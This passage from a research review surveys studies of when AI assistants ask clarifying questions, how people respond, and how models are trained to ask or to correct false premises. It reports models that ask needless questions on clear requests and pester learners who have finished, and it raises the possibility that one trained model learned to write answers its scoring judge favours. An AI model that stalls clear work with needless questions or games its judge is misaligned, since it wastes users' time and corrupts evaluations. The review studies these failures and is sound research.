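The instructions in SWE-Clar, ICAE-Bench and ClarEval told agents to ask questions, so their results can't show how often an agent would ask on its own. The best evidence on that comes from UnderspecBench and from 300 further sessions in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. In those 300 sessions, agents doing simulated office work had a tool for asking the user and decided for themselves whether to use it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the task and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

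The paper concludes that these questions came too late to help when the goal was missing. That may be right, but the evidence that goals must be supplied early comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On the office tasks, supplying the goal early made no clear difference, largely because the agents usually failed even with complete instructions. The rates at which agents asked are therefore more informative than the conclusion about timing. They also show how much models differ in their default tendency to ask when given the same tasks and tool.

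Anthropic analyzed real use of Claude Code, covering 500,000 interactive sessions according to a chart caption reproduced by MarketNews. As tasks grew more complex, Claude asked questions more often and users interrupted it more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The most common reasons Claude stopped were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to seek diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%), according to *How much freedom do we give AI agents* by the software company Darwin AI.

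A deployed agent can therefore ask questions often, at least while a user is present. But comparing questions with interruptions doesn't show whether Claude asked enough, because users can interrupt only when they notice a problem. Anthropic would also need to count the unclear requests on which Claude went ahead without asking. Given the 13% figure, a raw count of stops would greatly overstate how often the agent was checking what the user meant.

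Asking is also not always the best response to an incomplete instruction. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that the project turned out to need. However, an agent that looked at the project could have worked out 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. In the paper's main example, a user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks for a feature that retries the payment. The records show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the user wouldn't reveal this problem, as with the missing backup.

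Liu, Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the user doesn't know some of the requirements but the agent can discover them from the code, the records or its own experiments. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with partial instructions than with full ones. They could question the simulated user, but the missing facts were in the project. In many failures, the agent either never opened the record it needed or fixed only the case the user had reported and missed the rule behind it.

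## Studies with human participants

In studies with human participants, researchers can ask people what they meant instead of inferring it from a log or deciding it in advance. They can then look for misunderstandings that nobody noticed, measure the problems these cause, and find out whether people mind being asked clarifying questions.

### Finding disagreements that nobody noticed

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "illusion of alignment" for false common ground. In its example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code, and the engineer agrees. A week later, the lead expects the engineer to know an old codebase that uses the Lua version of Torch, but the engineer has been studying PyTorch, the modern version. Their conversation had contained no hesitation, contradiction or correction.

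They define the hidden disagreements in a conversation as

*M* = {*ι* : *cᵢ*(*ι*) ≠ *cⱼ*(*ι*) for some participants *i* and *j*}.

Here *ι* is an issue that matters in the conversation, and *cᵢ*(*ι*) is what participant *i* would commit to on that issue afterwards. In the example, the issue is what to learn, and the two commitments are Lua Torch and PyTorch.

A language model reads the transcript and writes multiple-choice questions about points that the participants may have understood differently. Each participant answers alone. If two of them choose different options, they may have a disagreement that doesn't show in the transcript. Asking them directly whether they disagree wouldn't help, because they believe they agree.

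Liu and colleagues tested whether questions written by AI models could reveal hidden disagreements after 18 real working meetings. The 43 participants were already working together on the tasks they discussed. They answered a set of questions from each of three models, without knowing which model had written which set, and then judged whether each difference in their answers was a real disagreement that the meeting had left unresolved. A small model that the researchers had trained for this purpose wrote the best questions, which revealed an average of 2.89 confirmed hidden disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4's questions.

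The figure of 2.89 disagreements per meeting includes every one that at least one participant confirmed. It falls to 1.89 if a majority had to confirm each disagreement, and even if everyone had to, it is still 1.22. Liu and colleagues prefer the loosest rule because sometimes only the person with the different interpretation can recognise the problem. But the others may have had good reason to reject a disagreement, for example because the group had already discussed the point or the options meant much the same. The questions may also have created some disagreements, since someone who had never considered a point still had to choose an answer. Nobody checked whether the disagreements caused trouble later, so some may have been too minor to matter.

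These meetings between people show that false common ground occurs and offer a way to detect it, but they don't show how often it occurs with AI assistants. An assistant usually shares less background with the user than a colleague does, which should make misunderstandings more likely, but many requests to assistants are much simpler than a project meeting.

To compare more models, the researchers generated 300 test conversations with disagreements planted in them and had another model play the participants. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision (the share of its questions that revealed a planted disagreement) and recall (the share of planted disagreements that it found):

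*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

GPT-5.4 scored highest of the nine off-the-shelf models, averaging 49.5% per conversation. When the researchers asked it just to list the hidden disagreements, it scored 32.2%. When they gave it each speaker's private goals and assumptions and had it write questions again, it scored 82.0%. Most of the difficulty therefore came from information that wasn't in the transcript. Only about a quarter of the planted disagreements were about the meaning of a term, as with Torch. Others were about things like the standard for success or the scope of the work, so a search for ambiguous words would miss most of the disagreements.

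### What people do with medical advice

The harm from a misunderstanding is easier to measure when the question has a correct answer. In an Oxford-led study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

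| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, attribute this to users' difficulty in giving models the necessary context. That difficulty explains part of the result, since the user's first message left out some of the relevant information in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely.

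But roughly half of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. GPT-4o suggested at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about 29 percentage points below the models' average when they worked alone. The share of people who gave a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 31 points lower. The earlier loss includes cases where the model misinterpreted what the user did say. The later loss includes misread advice, but some users may instead have distrusted the model or picked the wrong condition from several it suggested.

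In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Germany read a description of a real patient's symptoms and judged whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only self-care. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app for assessing symptoms, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% to 54.2%). Participants' omissions can't explain ChatGPT's result, because the researchers entered the symptoms themselves.

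Most people (83%) kept their original answer after reading ChatGPT's advice. Of the 50 who changed it, 39 chose more urgent care, and the share of self-care cases that people judged correctly fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. In separate interviews, one participant had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent but became confused because ChatGPT listed the most serious possibilities first.

The advice may have been too cautious, so the result doesn't show that people misunderstood good advice. A systematic review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that language models working alone chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases, compared with 47% to 62% for laypeople. ChatGPT may therefore have added little to people's own judgment. The models in both trials date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may give better advice and ask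 more questions.

People may leave out important details because they don't know which ones matter. In a small pilot for *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students read about real civil cases for two minutes, then described them from memory to a legal assistant. Their descriptions were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%, though the law students may also have found the cases easier to remember. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 people who asked chatbots about their health worried about leaving something out. Such people know that something may be missing but can't tell what, so a specific question from the assistant would help them more than an invitation to say more.

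### Whether people want to be questioned

Sayres and colleagues at Google tested how people with their own health questions react when an assistant asks for more information. In their first study, ten people tried two versions of an assistant. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for four turns before answering. Eight preferred the version that asked first, and some said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

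When the questions appeared inside long responses, only one of ten participants answered them directly, compared with nearly everyone in the earlier study. The others didn't always notice the questions or think they mattered, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". Even a good question can therefore go unanswered because the user doesn't realise they're meant to reply.

The researchers then put the questions in the main column of the chat and the assistant's best answer so far in a column beside it. In a blinded comparison, 130 people used this version and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash assistant. The new version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary assistant. People found the new version more helpful and better tailored to them, and thought it asked more relevant questions and understood their goals better. They had no clear preference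 on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose for a future topic. The layout may explain some of the difference, and the researchers didn't measure whether the answers were correct or led to better decisions about care.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that people liked good questions. They asked 180 people to judge an assistant's plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or finding a flat. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two multiple-choice questions before each plan. Only 17% of those participants agreed that answering took extra effort. But the questions were short, and the researchers had picked them from a larger set for their relevance, so the result doesn't apply to an assistant that asks many questions or poor ones.

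Other studies show when questions become annoying. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, found that students under time pressure resisted compulsory sequences of questions and wanted quick orientation before slower reasoning. In Quan, Ding and colleagues' *PAIR* (2026), a study of an assistant for emotional support, 14 of 19 participants valued the assistant's clarifying and follow-up questions, but one complained that the questions weren't on "the right track". People seem willing to answer questions if they can see how the answers will help and have time to give them.

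### Feeling understood

Quan and colleagues also tested whether people feel better understood when an assistant estimates their emotions more accurately. Over 14 days, the 19 participants had 1,093 sessions in which they described an event and discussed it with the assistant. Before each discussion, they rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were and how much in control they felt, each on a scale from 1 to 9. The assistant estimated the same ratings from their descriptions but never showed them its estimates. Its average error was 1.20 points for pleasantness, 1.65 for intensity and 1.30 for control.

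Participants rated how well the assistant had understood them at an average of 5.45 out of 7. If accurate estimates made people feel understood, these ratings should be lower when the errors were larger, which would give a clearly negative correlation. The 95% intervals for the correlations all included zero:

| Estimate | Correlation between its error and feeling understood |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.17 to 0.15 |
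| Intensity | −0.08 to 0.13 |
| Control | −0.05 to 0.26 |

The study found little relation between feeling understood and the accuracy of the numerical estimates. The feeling may still have had a basis, since the assistant could misjudge how angry someone was but grasp why, and participants could judge only what it said. Most understanding ratings were also fairly high, which makes any relation harder to detect. Still, a developer couldn't use these ratings to tell whether the assistant's estimates were accurate.

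Quan and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.13) between feeling understood and improvement in mood. On average, participants' mood fell slightly in sessions where they corrected the assistant and improved in other sessions. The study had no control group, so it is unclear whether misunderstandings worsened people's mood or people whose mood wasn't improving were more likely to correct the assistant.

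In their experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that feeling understood can make people less careful. Each participant judged three plans against a list of requirements that stayed on screen. One plan met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. The researchers planted the same faults whether or not the assistant had asked questions.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
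| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty plans, so the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed (22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them). Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant had used people's answers to fit the plan to their preferences. Without questions, it picked among the options at random.

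People accepted 60% of plans with a fault in a part that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. In one example, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock personally or have someone else do it. It followed the user's choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the user needed it installed within one. The question had settled only who would install the lock, but people seem to have treated the whole subject as settled. Zheng and colleagues note that they can't separate this effect from the appeal of seeing one's own choice in the plan.

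Many people missed the faults even when the assistant asked no questions. After the researchers explained each fault, participants said they had noticed it in 50% of cases without questions and 40% with them, but this difference could also be due to chance. Both figures may be too high, because people can easily claim to have noticed a fault after someone points it out. Factual errors were even harder to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement but only one identified a factual error, which participants could have found by checking the assistant's sources.

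These results don't mean that assistants should stop asking questions, because the experiment kept the number of faults constant and so left out the main benefit of a question, which is to prevent mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes faulty plans at a rate *e* without questions and *e′* with them. At the acceptance rates in the table, users would accept faulty plans at rates of 0.39*e* and 0.52*e′*. Asking would therefore reduce the number of accepted faults if *e′* were below 0.75*e*, which means the questions would need to prevent more than a quarter of the faults. Questions that clear up a real ambiguity could easily prevent that many, unlike questions asked mainly to seem attentive.

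The experiment also shows a limit of satisfaction ratings. Users who rate a whole conversation can see how a question helped later on, which judges of single replies cannot, but they may miss a fault that the conversation made them less likely to check for.

### Learners who say they understand

An assistant can also create false common ground by accepting a user's claim to have understood. Tutors often face this problem, because students may not know what they have missed, and both tutor and student may find it awkward to expose a gap. The teacher interviewed for *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* tested understanding by changing the conditions of a problem. Students who could follow a worked example often couldn't solve the altered version, which the paper calls "fake understanding".

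In preliminary experiments for *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents* (2025), language models taught programming to simulated students and decided when to end each session. They tended to stop too early because they overlooked gaps in the students' knowledge. The researchers then had a separate program make the decision, with access to information about both the tutor and the student that no tutor has with a real learner.

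A tutor can also keep checking for too long. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 UK pupils aged 13 to 15. Human tutors reviewed every message to pupils from LearnLM, an AI model adapted for teaching, and edited or rewrote about a quarter of them. Of these changes, 44.3% adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. One tutor described LearnLM asking pupils to explain a correct answer when they wanted to leave, and a typical reply was "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing."

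The pupil may have been right, and the trial doesn't show how often such claims were true. But it illustrates why a correct answer just after help is weak evidence of lasting understanding. Pupils who got a question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM supervised by a tutor. They then tried the same question again and later moved on to a new topic.

| Help received | Correct on the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
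|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with supervision | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors outperformed hints by about 26 percentage points on the repeated question but only 4.5 points on the next topic. LearnLM's advantage over hints fell from about 28 points to 10. Some decline is expected, because nobody had yet taught the pupils the next topic. Even so, a tutor who judged success by the repeated question would greatly overestimate how much the chat helped with later work. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4.

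Pupils' ratings provided little evidence about these differences. Those who had chatted with a tutor rated the help at 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for those who had received hints, but only 27 pupils answered the survey. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI tutors and found that researchers often assess teaching quality but much less often measure learning, especially after a delay. They conclude that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how the tutor teaches, how engaged the learner is and how researchers measure the result.

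None of these studies compared a tutor that accepts "I understand" with one that tests it. The teacher's method is still a sensible model for other assistants, because people have to use what they have learned instead of saying whether they understood. If a user says "makes sense" after an explanation of synchronised folders, the assistant could ask what will happen to the online copies when the user empties the folder on the laptop. If the user answers that the copies will stay online, the assistant can correct the mistake before any files are lost.

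## Attempts to train assistants to ask and to challenge

Telling a model to ask questions usually makes it ask more often without making it much better at choosing when to ask. Since 2024, several groups have tried changing the training instead. Most give a small open model a request with something missing, have another model play a user who knows the missing part, and reward the first model if its questions lead to a better result. The methods differ in how they measure that result, and only some also teach the model to answer clear requests without asking questions.

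### Learning from the final answer

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained Mistral 7B on the best of its own questions. GPT-4 wrote 110 short biographies and 25,500 ideal answers to everyday requests, each answer tailored to the person in one biography. For each pairing of a request and a person, Mistral saw only the request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and held ten conversations in which it questioned another model playing the person. The researchers kept the conversation after which the original Mistral assigned the ideal answer the highest probability. They then fine-tuned Mistral on its questions in the conversations they kept and on the answers it gave after them.

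After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Better questions explain only part of this, because when the original Mistral wrote its answers from the trained model's conversations, it won 57% of comparisons after two rounds and 50% after three. The trained model had therefore also learned to make better use of what people told it. It hadn't learned when to ask, because the researchers set the number of questions in each training conversation. A version trained on questions alone lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

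Zhang and colleagues used simulated users in place of human raters to test their proposal to judge a clarifying question only after the user has replied and the assistant has answered. For each factual question, a model wrote several clarifying questions. An ordinary preference model, trained on judgments of single replies, ranked them without seeing what came next. The new method ranked them by how many simulated users got the answer they wanted. The table shows how well the final answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

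| Model | Answers at once | Always asks, fine-tuned only | Always asks, single-reply ranking | Always asks, future-turn ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

This comparison keeps the candidate questions the same and changes only the reward, which the experiments on grounding acts did not do. Looking ahead produced better questions with all three models. But every model in the last three columns asked every time, so the result concerns which question a model learns to ask, not whether it learns to ask. The future-turn ranking also used the correct answers, which the ordinary preference model didn't have.

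The simulated users may have helped too much, because each was given the answer it was supposed to want, which a person asking a factual question wouldn't have. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. For Llama 2, asking clarifying questions raised the score on unambiguous questions from 25 to 38, although these had nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions help even with clear requests, but hints seem a more likely explanation.

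They also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, it asked for clarification on 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, while asking on a random 56% would have scored 23.4. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It had barely learned to recognise ambiguity, though it was somewhat better than chance at answering directly when its own answer was right.

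### Contrasting asking with answering

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) more directly trains a model to choose between asking and answering. Its method, ACT, uses pairs of replies in which one asks and the other answers. For example, if the right next step is to ask which year the user means, the preferred reply asks and the rejected one, written by Gemini, answers. During training the model also writes its own reply, which becomes the rejected one if it makes the wrong choice. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation where necessary, and the reply counts as preferred only if the final answer is good enough.

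One of their tests used PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about financial tables in which most questions are clear. They started from Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral already fine-tuned on UltraChat and trained with preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, the same data that Shaikh and colleagues used. The table shows how well each method taught the model to choose between asking and answering. The score gives both choices equal weight, so a model can't do well by always answering.

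| Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary preference optimisation | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 |
| 250 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |

ACT's advantage is large with 50 examples and small with 250. A few hundred examples of any kind were enough to teach a model that had already been through preference optimisation whether to ask or answer. This is what one would expect if the model had lacked examples of asking. The answers reached at the end of a conversation improved less. With 50 examples, they scored 61.9 under ACT and 61.3 under ordinary fine-tuning.

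### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (2025) applies the idea of looking ahead to conversations of any length. After each possible reply, the method simulates how the conversation might continue, scores each complete conversation against the user's goal, and averages the scores. In simplified notation, the reward for a reply is

*MR* = *E*[*R*(*t*, *F* | *g*)].

Here *t* is the conversation up to and including the reply, *F* is a simulated continuation, *g* is the user's goal and *R* is the score of the whole conversation.

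In the desktop example, where 80% of users want the files removed, this reward should favour asking. If 99% of the simulated users wanted them removed and the assistant only moved them to the recycle bin, guessing would earn 0.985 on average, compared with 0.9 for asking, so training would favour guessing. A model trained this way learns how often asking is worthwhile with its simulated users, but real users may want different things.

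### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

A score for the whole conversation doesn't show whether a good result came from the question, the reply or the final answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this with CIGAsk, which adds two signals to the score for the final answer. Leaving out some details, the reward is

*R* = *F* + 0.3*G* + *B*.

*F* measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. *G* measures how much the user's reply helped. To calculate it, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer *y* with the reply in the conversation and again with the reply deleted:

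*G* = ln *P*(*y* | with the reply) − ln *P*(*y* | without the reply).

The researchers limit *G* to between −0.5 and 2, so that one reply can't dominate the reward.

The bonus *B* depends on whether the dataset labels the user's question as ambiguous. If the question is ambiguous, the model gets 0.3 for asking for clarification and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the question is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking but gets nothing extra for answering directly, which is why Li and colleagues call the bonus asymmetric.

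In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the answer is 73,260. Suppose, for illustration, that the frozen model gives that answer a probability of 30% before the user names the year and 90% afterwards. *G* is then ln 3, or about 1.1, and adds 0.33 to the reward.

| What the model does | *F* | 0.3*G* | *B* | Total |
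|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Which period are you asking about?" and answers 73,260 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.63 |
| Asks "Could you provide more context?" and answers 131,028 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Answers 73,260 without asking | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Answers 131,028 without asking | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

The vague question gets no information reward because the user only repeats the request. A lucky guess gets less than half as much reward as a good question. Training doesn't use these totals directly. The model makes five attempts at each question, and the method compares *F* and *B* across whole attempts. It compares *G* separately and credits it only to the words of the question that produced it.

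Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, with GPT-4o simulating the user, and tested it on 1,952 questions. They also removed each signal in turn. The first two columns of results use the same scale as *F*.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Answer score | Answer score after asking | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose whether to ask | 0.481 | 0.418 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
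| Fine-tuned only | 0.581 | None asked | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded for the final answer | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and *G* | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and *B* | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding only the final answer hardly taught the model to ask, even though a simulated user was there to reply. Training started from a model that never asked, and a reward can't reinforce questions that a model almost never tries. Removing the one-turn limit is therefore not enough on its own. Most of the incentive to ask came from the bonus *B*, while *G* improved the answers that followed.

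The 26% in the last row is a bigger problem than it looks, because only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. At these rates, in every hundred questions, the full method would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests would be needless. The method doesn't always produce this many needless requests. Gemma 2 9B, trained in the same way, asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be chance.

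Li and colleagues also report that CIGAsk beat ACT on the same Zephyr model, scoring 0.709 against 0.681. But the ACT figures they quote match those Chen and colleagues got from 250 examples, while CIGAsk could draw on more than 15,000 training questions. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method learns more from the same data.

### Information gain for agents

Deng and colleagues use a similar reward for agents that handle customer service tasks with software tools. They leave the agent unchanged and train a small separate model, Qwen3 1.7B, as a "clarifier". After each action by the agent, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent. The reward for a question is the change in the average log-probability of a written description of the user's goal, and the reward for silence is zero.

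In one example, a customer wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. When the clarifier asks how the customer wants to pay, the average log-probability rises from −3.26 to −2.62, which gives a reward of about 0.65. When it asks whether the customer still wants the exchange, the reward is −0.05, because the reply adds no information. The method needs a full description of what the user wants, but unlike CIGAsk, it doesn't need labels that mark requests as ambiguous, because a needless question tends to score lower than asking nothing.

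The two groups disagree about which model should calculate the information gain. Li and colleagues found that using the model being trained, instead of a frozen copy, cut their answer score from 0.795 to 0.607. Deng and colleagues used the model being trained and their reward rose steadily, so a frozen copy doesn't seem necessary in every setting.

The clarifier was trained on online shopping tasks and tested with five agents on 115 new shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. With an untrained clarifier more than four times as large, which asked 2.6 questions per task, success was 23.0%. The trained clarifier's gain was larger on the airline tasks, a type it had not been trained on, at 5.4 percentage points, but that is fewer than three tasks per agent.

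Another comparison supports Zhang and colleagues' argument against judging questions in isolation. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with no clarifier, 13.2% with a clarifier whose reward came from a model that ranked questions by quality, and 17.8% with a clarifier given the information reward. Even when the simulated user stated the whole goal at the start, the agent succeeded in only 18.0% of tasks, so unclear requests explain few of its failures.

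The clarifier can also ask too late, because it is called only after the agent has acted. One user wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and it wasn't clear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or the whole booking. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which the user meant.

### Using the reply

A clarifying question helps only if the model can use the answer. Su and Healey tried to separate asking from using the answer by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC. They measured how often each model asked about ambiguous questions, and how often its final answer was right when it had correctly chosen whether to ask or answer.

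| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about ambiguous questions | 0.3% | 68.1% | 5.3% | 71.3% |
| Right answer to an ambiguous question after asking | 0% | 28.4% | 0% | 18.0% |
| Right answer to a clear question without asking | 31.9% | 38.0% | 23.5% | 35.7% |

They conclude that interpreting the user's reply is the critical gap, but the table supports a weaker claim. The trained models got fewer than 40% of clear questions right, even though these involved no reply to interpret. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the financial questions themselves. Accuracy on ambiguous questions was lower by about 10 percentage points for Llama and 18 for Qwen. Part of that drop comes from the models asking the wrong question, because the simulated user answered "irrelevant" unless the model's question matched the one in the dataset.

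Extra practice conversations written by GPT-4o helped only a little. One additional exchange per conversation raised Llama's overall accuracy from 34% to 38%, and nine raised it to 40%.

These experiments also qualify one of the CIGAsk results. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B never asked after fine-tuning alone, but Su and Healey got the same model to ask about most ambiguous questions on the same benchmark with fine-tuning alone. After 50 examples, Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model had also begun to learn when to ask. The failure was probably specific to Li and colleagues' short warm-up. Their later training did reward the final answer, and their model's answers after asking were fairly close to the correct ones, which suggests that such a reward helps a model use the reply. However, they measured word overlap instead of correctness, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

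### Training models to correct false premises

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained models to ask for missing details and correct false premises. They built a benchmark, AskBench, by having a language model rewrite questions from mathematics, medicine and other subjects. One kind of rewrite removed or blurred details, such as the age and medical history of a patient with chest pain. The other kept the details but added a confident false claim, such as that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by stimulating insulin. Each question came with a checklist of the details to ask for or the claims to correct.

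They made training questions in the same way and based the reward on the checklist. When details were missing, the model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that covered nothing on the list. It gained 0.8 for a question that covered part of the list and 1 for a question that covered all of it. At the end, it gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and lost 2 if it was still asking.

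CIGAsk scores a question by its effect on the answer, whereas this reward counts the checklist items the question covers. Asking about a detail that doesn't change the answer therefore earns as much credit as asking about one that does. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of the questions with missing details, they found a few whose checklists included details that weren't decisive. The reward also favours asking for everything at once, and the lists of missing details averaged 3.7 items.

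The researchers trained one Qwen2.5 7B model on missing details and another on false claims, then tested both models on both kinds of question. The table gives percentages, and "Resolved" means that the model had covered the whole checklist before it answered.

| Model | Missing details: resolved | Missing details: right answer | False claims: resolved | False claims: right answer | False claims: asked a needless question |
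|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 21.4 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 44.3 | 0.8 |
| Trained on missing details | 67.9 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 21.0 |
| Trained on false claims | 80.7 | 61.7 | 89.4 | 54.8 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 12.4 | 56.7 | 74.9 | 84.0 | 2.5 |

Training on false claims made the model much more likely to correct them, but it reached the right answer less often than the model trained on missing details. It also asked a needless question in nearly half of the conversations. The paper's own example of a good exchange suggests why. The user asks about metformin and gets its mechanism wrong. The assistant corrects the mistake, then asks whether the user meant metformin, even though the user had already named it. It could have given the correction and the answer in the same message.

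Each model improved at the task it hadn't trained on, so asking and correcting seem to rely partly on the same skill. But none of the methods described here trains a single model on both. Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure to train a separate model for each task, and the other methods train models only to ask.

The main risk of training a model to challenge is that it will dispute true premises more often, as happened with Zhu and colleagues' rewritten instructions. AskBench doesn't measure this. The nearest evidence comes from a separate set of vague and clear tasks. The untrained model answered all the clear tasks without asking anything, while the model trained on missing details did so for 62.5% of them and the one trained on false claims for 50%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop makes sense, though,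 because every training question had something wrong with it.

Ordinary exam scores don't settle the matter either. On the original MedQA questions, the model trained on false claims scored 99.2%, up from 65.3% before training and above Gemini's 94.3%. Practice in correcting premises is unlikely to give a 7-billion-parameter model that much medical knowledge. One possible cause is overlap between the training and test questions. Another is that the model learned to write answers that the judge scores highly, since the same judge supplied the training rewards and scored the tests. Zhao and colleagues found that other judges agreed closely with it on 50 conversations, but those conversations were about missing details.

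### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users shape what a model learns to ask. In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, the simulated user revealed the next part of its goal in response to any vague question, so the model soon learned to keep asking things like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" They fixed this by having the simulated user reply "No, that's all" to vague questions. Neither version closely matches real people, who may have more to say but not know which details matter.

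An unreliable simulated user causes a different problem. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and it asked about 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%. The small model's reply fitted its assigned intention in only one of eight conversations checked. When asked which period it meant, it answered "Fiscal Year 2019", although its assigned intention was to find the change between two quarters. Real users also misread questions, so a model trained only with accurate replies may handle such mistakes poorly. STaR-GATE's win rate likewise fell from 72% to between 62% and 65% when other models played the user.

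Simulated users also give in easily. In the metformin example, the user accepts the correction at once and admits to having confused two drugs. The patients in *The Patient Is Always Right?* objected instead, and the models often changed their diagnoses. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people became less careful after a good question, but simulated users do not.

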